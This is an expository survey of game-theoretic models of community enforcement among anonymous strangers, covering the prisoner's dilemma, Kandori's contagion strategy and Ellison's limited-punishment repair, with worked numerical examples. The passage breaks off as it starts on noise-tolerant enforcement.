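# Community enforcement and contagion strategies under anonymous random matching

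## Cooperation among strangers: the game and what each player can see

Community enforcement is a way of keeping people honest in which anyone who cheats one partner is punished later by others. Economists study it with game theory, the mathematics of situations where each person's best choice depends on what others choose. This work mostly concerns large groups whose members deal with each other once and move on. The hardest case is anonymous random matching, in which players are randomly paired again each period and never learn who their partners are or what happened in other pairs. It isn't obvious that anyone would cooperate under these conditions.

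Online marketplaces are the everyday example of cooperation among strangers. eBay (2026) reports that nearly $80 billion worth of goods were sold on its site in 2025, and *eBay Q3 2026 Earnings* (Morton 2026) gives 147 million active buyers for the third quarter of 2026 (136 million without recent acquisitions). *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky 2022), a survey of the theory, uses these markets as a leading case because buyer and seller may live thousands of miles apart, often deal with each other only once, and can rely on the law only when misconduct is flagrant. Such a site lacks some of the protections of a village shop, where customers can look at the fruit before paying, return to the same seller week after week, and hear from neighbors whom to avoid (Resnick and Zeckhauser 2002, *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*).

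### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two collectors agree by message to swap items by post. Each must send a parcel before the other's arrives. Each can send the item as described (cooperate) or send junk (defect). The payoffs to one of them are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −l |
| **Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the extra profit from cheating someone who is honest, and l is what the honest party loses. Both are positive. Theorists usually also assume g < 1 + l, so that the pair earns more in total from an honest swap (2) than from one where one side cheats (1 + g − l).

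Suppose two collectors swap once and will never meet again. If the partner sends the real item, a collector gets 1 + g by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the partner sends junk, the collector gets 0 by defecting and −l by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so both send junk and get 0, although both would have got 1 if they had sent the real items.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles of this form in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story about prison sentences. An ordinary eBay sale is less symmetric than a swap because the buyer pays first, after which mainly the seller can cheat. The symmetric game ignores this difference so that one number can represent the temptation to cheat and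 another the damage it does.

### How a fixed pair escapes

Suppose the same two collectors swap every month, with no known last month. If they knew which month was the last, both would cheat in it, so good behavior the month before would go unrewarded, and so on back to the first month. Each collector values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff today. The discount factor δ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures patience and can also account for the chance that the relationship ends for some outside reason.

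Suppose each follows a simple rule: cooperate as long as both have always cooperated, and after any defection defect forever. A player who keeps to the rule earns 1 in every period, which is worth

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who cheats today earns 1 + g today and 0 ever after. Honesty is at least as good when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g, which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

If cheating doubles the day's profit (g = 1), next month must count for at least half as much as this month. With g = 3 the threshold rises to three quarters. The threshold doesn't depend on the loss l, because a player deciding whether to cheat an honest partner isn't at risk of getting junk.

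The fraction δ/(1 − δ) is the number of future meetings, with distant ones counting for less. Each meeting is worth 1 to a player if the pair still cooperates and 0 if cooperation has broken down. The condition is therefore equivalent to g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which means that the one-time gain from cheating must not exceed the value of the future cooperation it ends.

### Why the threat fails when partners change

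Economists usually trace the random-matching model to Rosenthal's *Sequences of Games with Varying Opponents* (1979). Rosenthal's players play a series of games against opponents who may change from game to game. They act on fixed hypotheses about how opponents behave, and Rosenthal looked for conditions under which those hypotheses are right on average and the players' actions are optimal given them. In the version that became standard, an even number N of players split into random pairs every period, and each pair plays the prisoner's dilemma once.

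Suppose the players can recognize one another, and each carries the fixed-pair rule over to every acquaintance separately: "if you cheat me, I will defect whenever I meet you again." The chance of meeting any particular person in a given period is 1/(N − 1). Cheating still earns g today, but it now costs 1 only in the periods when chance brings the two back together. The condition becomes

g ≤ δ/[(1 − δ)(N − 1)], or equivalently δ ≥ g(N − 1)/[1 + g(N − 1)].

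With N = 2 this reduces to the earlier condition. With g = 1 it simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/N, so a group of 10 needs δ of at least 0.9 and a group of 1,000 needs at least 0.999. Wolitzky states the general requirement that (1 − δ)N be small, which means that each pair meets often relative to how fast the players discount.

Suppose g = 1 and a trader discounts the future by 5 percent a year. If the trader makes one swap a month, the partner-by-partner threat works in groups of up to about 230 people. With one swap a day, it works in groups of up to about 7,000. But in a group of 7,000, two given people meet about once every nineteen years, so the victim has to remember the cheater for that long, and both have to be still trading.

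Resnick and Zeckhauser followed 1,000 eBay sellers, who made 168,680 sales from February to June 1999. In those five months, 89.0 percent of the seller-buyer pairs dealt with each other only once. Some 17.9 percent of sales were between people who had already traded, but most of these repeat purchases came within a few days, often because the buyer was combining items to save on shipping. Resnick and Zeckhauser think it best to count most of them as one interaction. A five-month window misses pairs who met again a year later, but a seller in 1999 still had little reason to fear losing one particular buyer's future business. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000), in *Reputation Systems*, describe the resulting temptation to cheat as "hit and run".

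Community enforcement relies on other players to punish cheating when the victim can't. This raises the question of what they can know about it, since they weren't there when it happened.

### What a player may observe

In nearly all of these models a player learns what the current partner did once their own match is over. The models differ in what else the player knows, above all before choosing an action. From least to most:

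1. *Only the player's own matches.* This is the anonymous case. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, spells it out: a player sees the actions in each of his own matches, but never the identity of a present or past opponent, and nothing about other matches. Refereeing for an academic journal, where people don't know whom they are dealing with, is one of Pei's examples.
2. *The partner's identity as well.* A player can recognize someone from an earlier match and treat that person differently from the rest. The player still doesn't know how the partner has treated anyone else.
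3. *The partner's record.* A player sees something about what the current partner did in matches with other people. On eBay this is the feedback score.
4. *Everything.* Every player sees every action in every match.

When players have the least information, a victim of cheating cannot single out the cheater for punishment and can only behave worse toward whoever they meet next. This may still be enough to sustain cooperation. In the model of Glenn Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), defection spreads from victim to victim like a contagion until it reaches the original cheater, and this prospect deters patient players from cheating.

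Players who know their partner's identity can use the partner-by-partner threat, within the limits just derived. But they can't learn how a stranger has behaved from identity alone. A marketplace with usernames but no ratings would be an example.

A record lets people punish a cheater even if they have met neither the cheater nor the victim. When a seller cheats one buyer and gets a bad rating, later buyers see it and some of them stay away. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues list what this needs to work: sellers who expect to be around for a while, feedback that reaches later buyers, and buyers who let it guide their choices. Records vary widely in content, from a full list of past actions in Takahashi's *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play* (2010) to a simple label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, in Michihiro Kandori's *Social Norms and Community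 Enforcement* (1992). The ordering is a little loose here, because a record could come without a name. A buyer might see that a seller has 200 good ratings without knowing whether this is the same seller as last spring.

When every player observes every action, the size of the population doesn't affect whether cooperation can be sustained. Suppose that after any defection, by anyone, all players defect forever. A cheater then gains g today and loses 1 in every later period, whoever the partners are. The condition for cooperation is therefore δ ≥ g/(1 + g), the same as for a fixed pair, with no N in it. Wolitzky concludes that under full observation there is no obvious reason why larger groups should find cooperation harder, but adds that full observation is hard to believe in for a large group. So in these models, cooperation among many strangers is difficult mostly because news of cheating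 doesn't spread well, and population size matters because it makes that problem worse.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

All of these arguments rest on threats, and a threat can seem effective even if the player would not carry it out. Game theorists judge threats by two standards, one weaker than the other.

The weaker concept is Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. A strategy here is a complete plan, including what to do in situations that may never arise. Suppose a buyer warns the seller of a $20 item, "If the item is not as described, I will sue." Suing would cost the buyer $200 in fees and the seller $300, and the seller could save $10 by sending a worse item. If the seller believes the warning, honesty is the better choice. The buyer loses nothing by planning to sue, because an honest seller never gives the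 buyer a reason to do it. Neither gains by changing plans alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

But if the seller sends the worse item anyway, the buyer must either write off at most $20 or spend $200 to get it back, and will surely write it off. A seller who foresees this will cheat. The Nash test does not reveal this problem because it counts only what the plans cost when everybody follows them.

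Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, closes the gap. It requires each player's plan to be the best one from every point onward, including points reached only if someone deviates. The lawsuit fails this test, but the fixed pair's threat passes because, after a defection, each expects the other to defect forever, so a player who went back to cooperating would lose l today and gain nothing later.

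When a partner unexpectedly defects, an anonymous player doesn't know what has happened in other matches and has to form a belief about it. Sequential equilibrium restricts these beliefs too. Roughly, players must reason as if everyone makes mistakes with a tiny probability, independently of everyone else. Someone who meets a defector in the first period therefore has to conclude that only this partner made a mistake, because defection by the whole population would take many independent mistakes at once. Believing that everyone had defected would make it easy to justify defecting from then on, but a player who thinks that nearly everyone else is still cooperating may not want to start punishing them. This is why a threat that deters cheating among anonymous players can be part of a Nash equilibrium without being part of a sequential equilibrium.

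### What a folk theorem establishes

The central positive results in this field are folk theorems, so called because game theorists knew the basic idea before anyone had published it. The standard version, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986, concerns a fixed group of players who observe everything. It applies to any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 0, since a player can always defect. Under some technical conditions, each such combination can be achieved in an equilibrium if the players are patient enough, using threats that they would carry out.

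The theorem covers both good and bad outcomes. A patient pair can sustain an average payoff of 1 each, but also one of about 0.1 each, for instance by cooperating in one period out of ten and punishing any departure from that schedule. Universal defection is an equilibrium at every level of patience, because a player who expects everyone to defect always does best by defecting too. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. They have to settle on the same one, a difficulty that the economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call the "missing choreographer". The problem may get worse in larger groups, but Wolitzky knew of no work in repeated games that had examined whether it does.

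How patient players must be to count as "sufficiently patient" can also depend on how many of them there are. Theorems of this kind typically fix the number of players first and then let patience rise as far as necessary. By that standard, even the partner-by-partner threat succeeds in a population of any size. With 147 million traders and g = 1, it works if δ is within seven billionths of 1. That result is true in the model but doesn't help a real buyer. For large groups, Wolitzky therefore prefers to let N and δ change together and ask how patient the players must be for a population of a given size.

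A folk theorem can be proved by finding a single equilibrium, however elaborate, in which people cooperate. A negative result, or anti-folk theorem, must show that almost no cooperation survives in any equilibrium of the kind considered, so where its assumptions hold, better coordination among the players would not help them sustain cooperation.

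## Contagion: how one defection spreads through a population

Under anonymous matching, victims can punish cheating only by defecting against later partners, who did nothing wrong. Kandori proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that this can be enough to keep a whole population honest, even though each member "knows nothing more than his personal experience".

### The contagion strategy

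Pei (2023), in *Community Enforcement Models with Complete Information*, describes Kandori's strategy with two private states, c and d. Players cooperate in state c and defect in state d. Everyone starts in c and stays there as long as all of their own matches have ended in mutual cooperation. After any other outcome, a player moves to d permanently. Players cannot see a partner's state before choosing an action.

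The rule moves the cheater to d as well as the victim, because a player who defects while in c has taken part in an outcome other than mutual cooperation. In the next period both of them defect against whomever they meet, and any partner still in c moves to d. State d therefore works like an infection without recovery. The number of infected players never falls, and it can at most double in one period, because each infected player meets only one person.

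If everyone follows the strategy, nobody defects and each player earns 1 per period. A cheater earns 1 + g from each healthy partner he meets, but he infects that partner, who then infects others, so fewer healthy partners remain. Once everyone is in state d, he earns nothing. He can't prevent this by cooperating again after one defection, because his victim keeps spreading defection.

### Four players

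Take a population of four in which Ann cheats Bob, and Carol and Dave are the other two. Ann earns 1 + g today, and she and Bob are now in state d. There are three equally likely ways to pair four people in the next period:

- With probability 1/3 Ann meets Bob again. Both defect and earn 0. Carol and Dave cooperate with each other and notice nothing, so two players are still infected.
- With probability 2/3 Ann and Bob each meet one of the healthy players. Ann earns 1 + g once more, and all four are then in state d, where they earn 0 forever.

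Write V for Ann's total discounted payoff from the moment two players are infected. Then

V = (1/3)δV + (2/3)(1 + g), which gives V = 2(1 + g)/(3 − δ).

Cheating is worth 1 + g today plus δV from tomorrow on, which adds up to (1 + g)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ). Honesty is worth 1/(1 − δ). Ann therefore stays honest if

(1 − δ)(1 + g)(3 + δ)/(3 − δ) ≤ 1.

With g = 0.2, this holds whenever δ is at least 1/3. The minimum would be 1/6 for a fixed pair and 3/8 for the partner-by-partner threat, which works only if players recognize one another. So even in this tiny group, the anonymous threat deters players who are slightly too impatient to be deterred by the partner-by-partner threat, because Carol and Dave end up punishing Ann as well.

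### How the threat weakens as the population grows

Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, carry out this calculation for any even N. They treat the number of infected players as a Markov chain, a random process in which the chances for the next period depend only on the current state. A cheater needs to know just one thing about this process, namely how many healthy partners he can still expect to meet. Let H be that number, starting with the partner he cheats first and counting later meetings at their discounted value. Each healthy partner brings him 1 + g and everyone else brings him nothing, so cheating doesn't pay if

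(1 + g)H ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

For four players H is (3 + δ)/(3 − δ), which gives back Ann's condition.

H stays small even in very large populations. When k players are infected, each of them meets a healthy partner with probability (N − k)/(N − 1), so on average k(N − k)/(N − 1) players become infected that period. This nearly doubles the number of infected players while k is small. Later, infected players mostly meet each other and the growth levels off. In a population of 1,000, one defection leads to about 16 infected players after four periods, 120 after seven, 640 after ten and 980 after twelve. As Wolitzky notes, this growth path is close to a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve of a simple epidemic.

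For large N the cheater's position is roughly this: he earns 1 + g for T periods and then nothing, where T is close to the base-2 logarithm of N. His gain from cheating is not worth it if

δ^T ≥ g/(1 + g).

This condition is the same as the fixed pair's, except that the punishment comes after T periods instead of one. Doubling the population adds only one period to the delay. The table applies the calculation to g = 1 and compares the result with the partner-by-partner threat. The figures for the two larger populations are based on the logistic approximation.

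| Players | Healthy partners a permanent cheater meets in all, without discounting | δ needed under contagion | δ needed partner by partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 147 million | 26.8 | 0.974 | 0.999999993 |

In a market the size of eBay, a permanent cheater would meet only about 27 honest partners before the whole market stopped cooperating. This estimate depends heavily on partners being drawn at random from everyone in it. If people mostly deal with a small circle, defection would take longer to spread from one circle to the next.

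Wolitzky shows that, in general, contagion strategies form a Nash equilibrium when (1 − δ) log N goes to 0. The population can therefore grow without limit as long as players become more patient, with 1 − δ shrinking faster than 1/log N. The partner-by-partner threat works only if (1 − δ)N is small, which is far more demanding. Under contagion, for any fixed δ below 1, a large enough population makes the delay before punishment so long that players gain by cheating.

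The speed of contagion also depends on how often an infected player can defect. *Cooperation in indefinitely repeated helping games* (Camera and Gioffré, 2022) studies a game in which chance picks one partner in each pair to decide whether to help the other. An infected player can pass the infection on only when he is the one deciding. With payoffs from earlier laboratory experiments, players need δ of about 0.81 to sustain cooperation in groups of 4, 0.87 in groups of 8 and 0.92 in groups of 32. After a single defection, the expected share of players still willing to cooperate is close to zero by round 10 in the two smaller groups and by round 15 in the largest.

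### Why a victim might keep cooperating

The calculation so far assumes that Bob will pass the defection on. This is enough for a Nash equilibrium, but in a sequential equilibrium Bob must want to punish, and he may not.

Suppose Ann cheats Bob in the first period, so Bob believes Carol and Dave are still healthy. The strategy requires him to defect in the next period. He could instead cooperate for one more period and then start defecting.

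With probability 1/3 he meets Ann, who defects. Defecting gives him 0 and cooperating gives him −l. His choice has no effect on the future, because both of them are already infected.

With probability 2/3 Bob meets a healthy player, say Carol, while Ann infects Dave. If Bob defects, he earns 1 + g and everyone is infected. If he cooperates, he earns only 1, but Carol stays healthy for another period, and he has a 1/3 chance of meeting her then and earning 1 + g by defecting. After that period she is infected whomever she met, since the other three all defect. Cooperating therefore lowers Bob's payoff today by g and raises his expected discounted payoff from the next period by δ(1 + g)/3.

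Putting the two cases together, Bob prefers to defect if

(1/3)l + (2/3)g ≥ (2/3) × δ(1 + g)/3,

or, after multiplying by 3 and rearranging,

2g − 2δ(1 + g)/3 + l ≥ 0.

With g = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, l must be at least 0.36. If l is smaller, Bob would rather slow the spread, so the threat meant to keep Ann honest isn't credible.

Bob cooperates with Carol to keep her available so that he can cheat her later, and he has more reason to do this the more he cares about the future. If g = 0.2 and l = 0.1, for example, he punishes only if δ is at most 0.625. Ann needs δ of at least 1/3 to stay honest, so the contagion strategy is a sequential equilibrium only when δ is between 1/3 and 0.625. The upper limit is unusual because more patience normally helps in folk theorems. Camera and Gioffré (2024), in *Cooperation in Temporary Partnerships*, show that a range of this kind exists for every positive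 l, and that its upper limit disappears once l is at least N − 2.

A player may not know how many others are infected, especially when he first meets a defector late in the game. Punishing is hardest to justify when only two players are infected. If three of the four were infected, Bob would need an l of only 0.09 to prefer punishing, because he would be more likely to meet a defector and would have fewer healthy players left to protect. Camera and Gioffré prove in their 2014 paper that, for any N, the required loss falls as the number of infected players rises. It is therefore enough to check that a player is willing to punish when he believes only two are infected.

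A larger temptation g makes cheating harder to deter, but it also makes punishing more attractive, because a player punishes by cheating the next partner. In the four-player game with δ = 0.95, Bob punishes for any positive l if g exceeds about 0.46.

Experimenters can use these conditions to check a design in advance. In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) put people in anonymous groups of four, with a 95 percent chance that the game continued after each period. Mutual cooperation paid 25 points each and mutual defection 10, while a lone defector got 30 and his partner 5. On the scale used here, g and l are both 1/3. Deterring the first defection requires δ of at least 0.44, and getting the victim to punish at δ = 0.95 requires l of at least 0.18. Both conditions hold, so full cooperation was an equilibrium in those groups, though not the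 only one.

### Kandori's theorem

Kandori dealt with the reluctant victim by assuming a large loss from cooperating with a defector. In the notation used here, he proved that for every g and N there are values l* and δ* < 1 such that the contagion strategy is a sequential equilibrium whenever l > l* and δ > δ*. Everyone then cooperates in every period, without names, records or news of other matches.

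The trouble is how large l may have to be. A victim who believes that only one other player is infected meets that player with probability 1/(N − 1). Only then does he suffer the loss l from cooperating. With probability (N − 2)/(N − 1) he meets someone healthy and can slow the spread. If w is the value next period of having one fewer infected player, he punishes when

l ≥ (N − 2)(δw − g).

In the four-player game, w = (1 + g)/3, so g = 0.2 and δ = 0.95 again give 0.36. Whenever δw is larger than g, the required loss grows with the size of the population. In a large population, the victim is unlikely to meet the cheater again, so the loss must be very large for such a small risk to matter.

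The bound of N − 2 comes from the same inequality. Camera and Gioffré prove that keeping one more player healthy brings an infected player, on average, less than one extra healthy partner over the whole future. Therefore δw < 1 + g, so δw − g < 1, and a loss of N − 2 is enough for any g and δ.

This condition is usually stricter than necessary, but the exact requirement is still severe. In a large population, the number of infected players roughly doubles each period early on, so starting with three instead of four delays the spread by about 0.415 periods (the base-2 logarithm of 4/3). For very patient players, w is then about 0.415(1 + g). With g = 0.2, l must be at least about 0.3(N − 2), or roughly 300 in a population of 1,000. Someone who sends a real item and gets junk back would have to lose as much as 300 honest swaps bring in. Pei calls the requirement implausible for large populations,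 and in this example it clearly is. But if g is above about 0.71, victims in a large population will punish even if l is tiny, because cheating the next partner is worth more than any delay.

Victims are more willing to punish when players can see some of what happens outside their own match. Camera and Gioffré (2014) consider players who observe the actions of a few randomly chosen others, without learning who they are. Defection then spreads faster, which lowers the patience needed to deter cheating. It also lowers the loss needed to make victims punish, because one person's restraint does less to slow the spread.

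The other is to keep pairs together for a while. In Camera and Gioffré's 2024 model, partners stay matched for a known number of periods and then draw new partners. A victim can retaliate directly against cheating in any period but the last, so the wider community is needed only to deter cheating in the last period. Players therefore confine community punishment to the last period of later partnerships and cooperate in the earlier periods. This weaker punishment deters only more patient players, but victims are more willing to carry it out. For the four-player game with g = 0.2 and l = 0.1, the workable range of δ rises from 0.33–0.625 to about 0.58–0.79 when partnerships last two periods, and to about 0.76–0.89 when they last four.

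### One mistake is enough

Even where l is large enough, a player following the strategy can never leave state d. An accidental defection sets off the same process as a deliberate one, because the victim can't tell them apart and the strategy doesn't permit forgiveness in either case.

Suppose 1,000 players each defect by accident once in 100,000 moves. Together they make 1,000 moves per period, so the first accident comes after about 100 periods on average. About 13 periods later, practically nobody cooperates, and cooperation never resumes. If δ is 0.9999, following the strategy earns these players an average of about 0.01 per period instead of 1. Greater patience makes this worse because the periods after the collapse count for more. A larger population doesn't help either, because with ten times as many players the first accident comes ten times as soon, while the spread takes only three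 or four periods longer.

Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that a single player who always defects completely destroys cooperation among patient players who use contagion strategies, even if no one defects by accident. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), Ellison showed that contagion "need not be extraordinarily fragile" when players make small, occasional mistakes, provided that the punishment is milder than Kandori's.

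## Limited punishment: Ellison's repair and its tolerance of mistakes

Kandori's contagion never ends, so patient victims may refuse to spread it, and a single mistake can ruin cooperation permanently. Ellison dealt with both problems by letting the punishment end at random.

### A shared random number

In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, all players see the same random number between 0 and 1 before each period, which could come from a daily lottery. If the number is above a cutoff q, everyone cooperates, whatever happened before. If it is at or below q, players follow the contagion strategy, in which those already punishing continue and anyone whose last match did not end in mutual cooperation joins them.

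After someone defects, each further period of punishment takes place with probability q, and the whole population returns to cooperation with probability 1 − q. Setting q = 1 gives Kandori's strategy, and q = 0 gives no punishment. The return to cooperation can be immediate, which leaves the defector unpunished.

Players have to return to cooperation at the same time because each wants to cooperate only if he expects the others to. A player who forgave on his own would be cooperating among people who were still defecting.

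### Two constraints on q

In the four-player example with g = 0.2, l = 0.1 and δ = 0.95, permanent contagion deters Ann from cheating, but her victim Bob won't punish. He would punish only if δ were at most 0.625.

With an amnesty, Ann still gains g by cheating today. If the punishment continues tomorrow, which happens with probability q, she is then worse off by some amount L than if she had stayed honest. Cheating doesn't pay if

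g ≤ δqL.

Only the periods before the next amnesty affect L, because afterwards Ann earns the same whether or not she cheated. Each of these periods counts for δ times as much as the one before and takes place with probability q, so she effectively discounts them by δq. Over these periods, she would earn 1/(1 − δq) by being honest and 2(1 + g)/(3 − δq) by cheating, which is her payoff under permanent contagion with δq in place of δ. L is the difference. At q = 0.351, δq is 1/3 and L is 1.5 − 0.9 = 0.6, so her expected loss is 0.2, exactly what she gains by cheating.

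For Bob's choice, too, the only change is that δq replaces δ, because he can exploit a player he has spared only if no amnesty comes first. If he cooperates for one more period, he gives up 0.167 on average for an expected benefit of about 0.267δq.

| q | Ann's expected loss from cheating (must be at least 0.2) | Bob's expected benefit from sparing a healthy player (must be at most 0.167) |
|---|---|---|
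| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.351 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 2.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 17.9 | 0.25 |

A higher q deters Ann more but also gives Bob more reason not to punish. Both constraints hold for q between about 0.35 and 0.66. At the bottom of that range, a defection leads to only about half a period of punishment on average. Camera and Gioffré (2014) showed that the signal has these opposite effects in a population of any size.

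### Why some q always works

Ellison proved that the result in the four-player example holds more generally. The proof uses a property of contagion called convexity, which means that each additional infected player reduces a defector's payoff by less than the one before.

Pei sets out the argument by fixing the whole future sequence of pairings and asking what changes if one more player, say Erin, is infected at the start. A defector's payoff changes only when he meets someone whom Erin has infected, directly or through others, and who would not otherwise be infected by then. He loses 1 + g in each such meeting. The more players are already infected, the fewer people catch the infection only because of Erin, and the less her infection lowers his payoff.

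At δq = 1/3, a defector's expected payoff before the next amnesty in the four-player game is 1.5 if he is the only one infected, 0.9 if two players are infected, 0.4 if three are, and 0 if all four are. The successive infections reduce his payoff by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4.

If q makes Ann indifferent between honesty and cheating, her gain g of 0.2 equals the discounted future payoff she loses from the first extra infection, (1/3) × 0.6. When Bob meets a healthy player, defecting also brings him g, but the infection he causes reduces his discounted future payoff by only (1/3) × 0.4, or 0.133, because Ann is infecting the other healthy player at the same time. He therefore prefers to defect. If he meets Ann instead, defecting saves him l. So Bob is willing to punish however small l is, and Ellison doesn't need the huge loss that Kandori had to assume.

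It remains to find the q that makes Ann indifferent. Let δ* be the lowest patience at which permanent contagion deters the first defection. Ann's and Bob's choices depend on δ and q only through their product, so more patient players can set

q = δ*/δ

and face the same incentives as players with patience δ* under permanent contagion. In the example δ* = 1/3, which gives q = 0.351.

This implies Ellison's theorem that, for every g, l and N, universal cooperation is the outcome of a sequential equilibrium whenever δ is above some threshold below 1. The threshold can be δ* itself, so the patience that deters cheating under permanent contagion is now also enough to make punishment credible. For 1,000 players with g = 1, δ* is still about 0.93. If those players are very patient, q is also about 0.93, and a punishment lasts around 14 periods, roughly as long as a defection takes to reach everybody.

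### Players who differ in patience

Ellison showed that a single q can work for all sufficiently patient players, even though the formula q = δ*/δ seems to require that everyone has the same discount factor and knows it. Convexity leaves a range of δq between the lowest value that deters cheating and the highest at which victims still punish, and a suitable q keeps δq in that range for every δ close to 1.

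In the four-player game, the range runs from 1/3 to 0.625. With q = 0.6, any player whose δ is at least 0.56 is willing both to cooperate and to punish. Players with δ = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 can belong to the same population, because each player's choice depends on his own patience and on what the others do, but not on how patient they are.

*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) examines equilibria in which the same strategies remain optimal for all high discount factors. If players receive only private signals about one another, and these signals are independent given the actions, the only such equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is defection in every round. Ellison's players have an advantage because they all learn from the public number at the same time whether to keep punishing.

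### Doing without the public number

Anonymous strangers may have no number that they all observe. Ellison softened the punishment without one by making the players behave as if they were less patient.

Suppose the four players split the periods into 15 separate games, with periods 1, 16, 31 and so on forming the first game and periods 2, 17, 32 and so on forming the second. They use permanent contagion within each game and ignore the other 14. If Ann cheats in period 1, Bob's next chance to punish comes in period 16. Rounds of the same game are 15 periods apart, so the discount factor between them is 0.95 to the power 15, or about 0.46. This is between 1/3 and 0.625, so Ann stays honest and Bob would punish. Any number of games from 10 to 21 keeps the discount factor in this range.

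The same technique works for any payoffs and any population size once δ is close enough to 1. Permanent contagion is an equilibrium for at least a small range of discount factors just above δ*. When players are this patient, successive powers of δ lie close together, so one of them must fall in that range.

Interleaving can leave gaps for less patient players. If l is close to zero in the four-player game, the range of discount factors that work for a single game shrinks to between 1/3 and 0.5. A player with δ = 0.55 is then too patient for a single game and too impatient for two interleaved ones. With the public number, the group could set q to the value it needs.

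Dropping the public number has other drawbacks. The number of games must suit every player's patience. With 15 games, the four-player scheme works for δ between about 0.93 and 0.97, but a player with δ = 0.99 would refuse to punish. Players also can't coordinate a return to cooperation. If one of them defects by accident in period 1, cooperation eventually ends for good in that game, which is played every fifteenth period. Later accidents end cooperation in the other games one by one.

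*Beyond Grim* (Camera and Gioffré, 2018) focuses on this kind of punishment. Players observe only their own matches and have no public signal. After a defection, a player defects once every T periods and cooperates in between. This works for the same ranges of patience as in partnerships that last T periods.

Ellison fixes the payoffs and requires players to be patient enough. Camera and Gioffré fix the players' patience and prove that some T works if the temptation g is small enough. For instance, with g = 0.01 and l = 0.1, a suitable T exists in the four-player game for every δ above 0.03. Very patient players should rarely punish such minor cheating, because they would not give up all future cooperation over it. Camera and Gioffré suggest this may be one reason people in laboratory experiments seldom punish forever.

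### Which mistakes the strategy survives

Under Ellison's strategy with the public number, cooperation returns with probability 1 after any sequence of defections. This suggests that occasional mistakes should do limited damage, but they also change incentives. At q = δ*/δ, a healthy player is indifferent between cooperating and cheating, so even a slight suspicion that someone else is already infected could lead them to cheat. Ellison therefore sets q a little higher, which convexity permits, so that players strictly prefer to cooperate when healthy and to punish when infected, and the equilibrium still holds when error rates are small.

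He assumed that each player defects by mistake with probability ε in every period, independently of the other players and of the past. The result on payoffs is

lim(ε→0) lim(δ→1) (average payoff) = 1.

The order of the limits matters. The formula holds the error rate fixed while the discount factor δ rises toward 1, and only then lets errors become rare. In the opposite order, Kandori's strategy would also satisfy the formula, because for any fixed δ, sufficiently rare errors lie so far in the future that players hardly care about them. When δ rises first, the collapse after the first error takes up almost all of the discounted future, and Kandori's players earn close to nothing.

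In the earlier example, 1,000 players each slip once in 100,000 moves, with g = 1. If they follow Ellison's strategy with q = 0.94 instead of permanent contagion, the population loses the equivalent of about ten periods of cooperation per slip. A slip happens about once every 100 periods, so roughly nine matches in ten still end in mutual cooperation.

The payoff result also holds for the interleaved games, even though, as Pei notes, cooperation there still breaks down in the long run. When players are more patient, they use more games, so each game's next round is always far enough away to be heavily discounted. If errors are rare, the collapse comes too late to reduce payoffs much.

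Both versions of the result fix the number of players before making errors rare. If the error rate stays at one in 100,000 and the population grows to a million, about ten players make a mistake in every period. Contagion is then almost always under way somewhere, and one more defection hardly changes when it will reach everybody. Fear of starting the collapse no longer deters Ann from defecting, because someone else will start it anyway.

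Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, show how serious this problem is for collective punishment in general. They study groups in which everyone sees the same public signal and independent noise of a fixed size affects each player's conduct. If the whole group is rewarded or punished together, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to be exponentially large in the number of players. When a punishment is harsh enough to matter to one person, either noise triggers it far too often or that person's conduct too rarely affects whether it happens. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to random matching, but contagion has the same weakness because it punishes everyone for what one player did.

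Penalties that single out the offender require much less patience, provided the group has enough information about individuals. Sugaya and Wolitzky point to a cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec, which monitors each member's sales and fines violators or seizes their syrup. Fear of a general price war doesn't seem to be why members obey.

Ellison's result also does not cover errors that persist in the same player. After an amnesty, his players can expect nearly everyone to cooperate, because past slips do not predict future ones. But someone who keeps meeting defectors may come to suspect that some people always defect, and an amnesty would not change those people. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that the possibility of such players can rule out cooperation altogether.

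### Constant noise when partners' histories are visible

In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) determine how much cooperation a large population can sustain when noise is substantial and never goes away. Their players are not anonymous in the sense used so far, because each player sees the current partner's entire history of successes and failures. A match succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails otherwise, so a failure doesn't reveal whether anyone cheated or who did.

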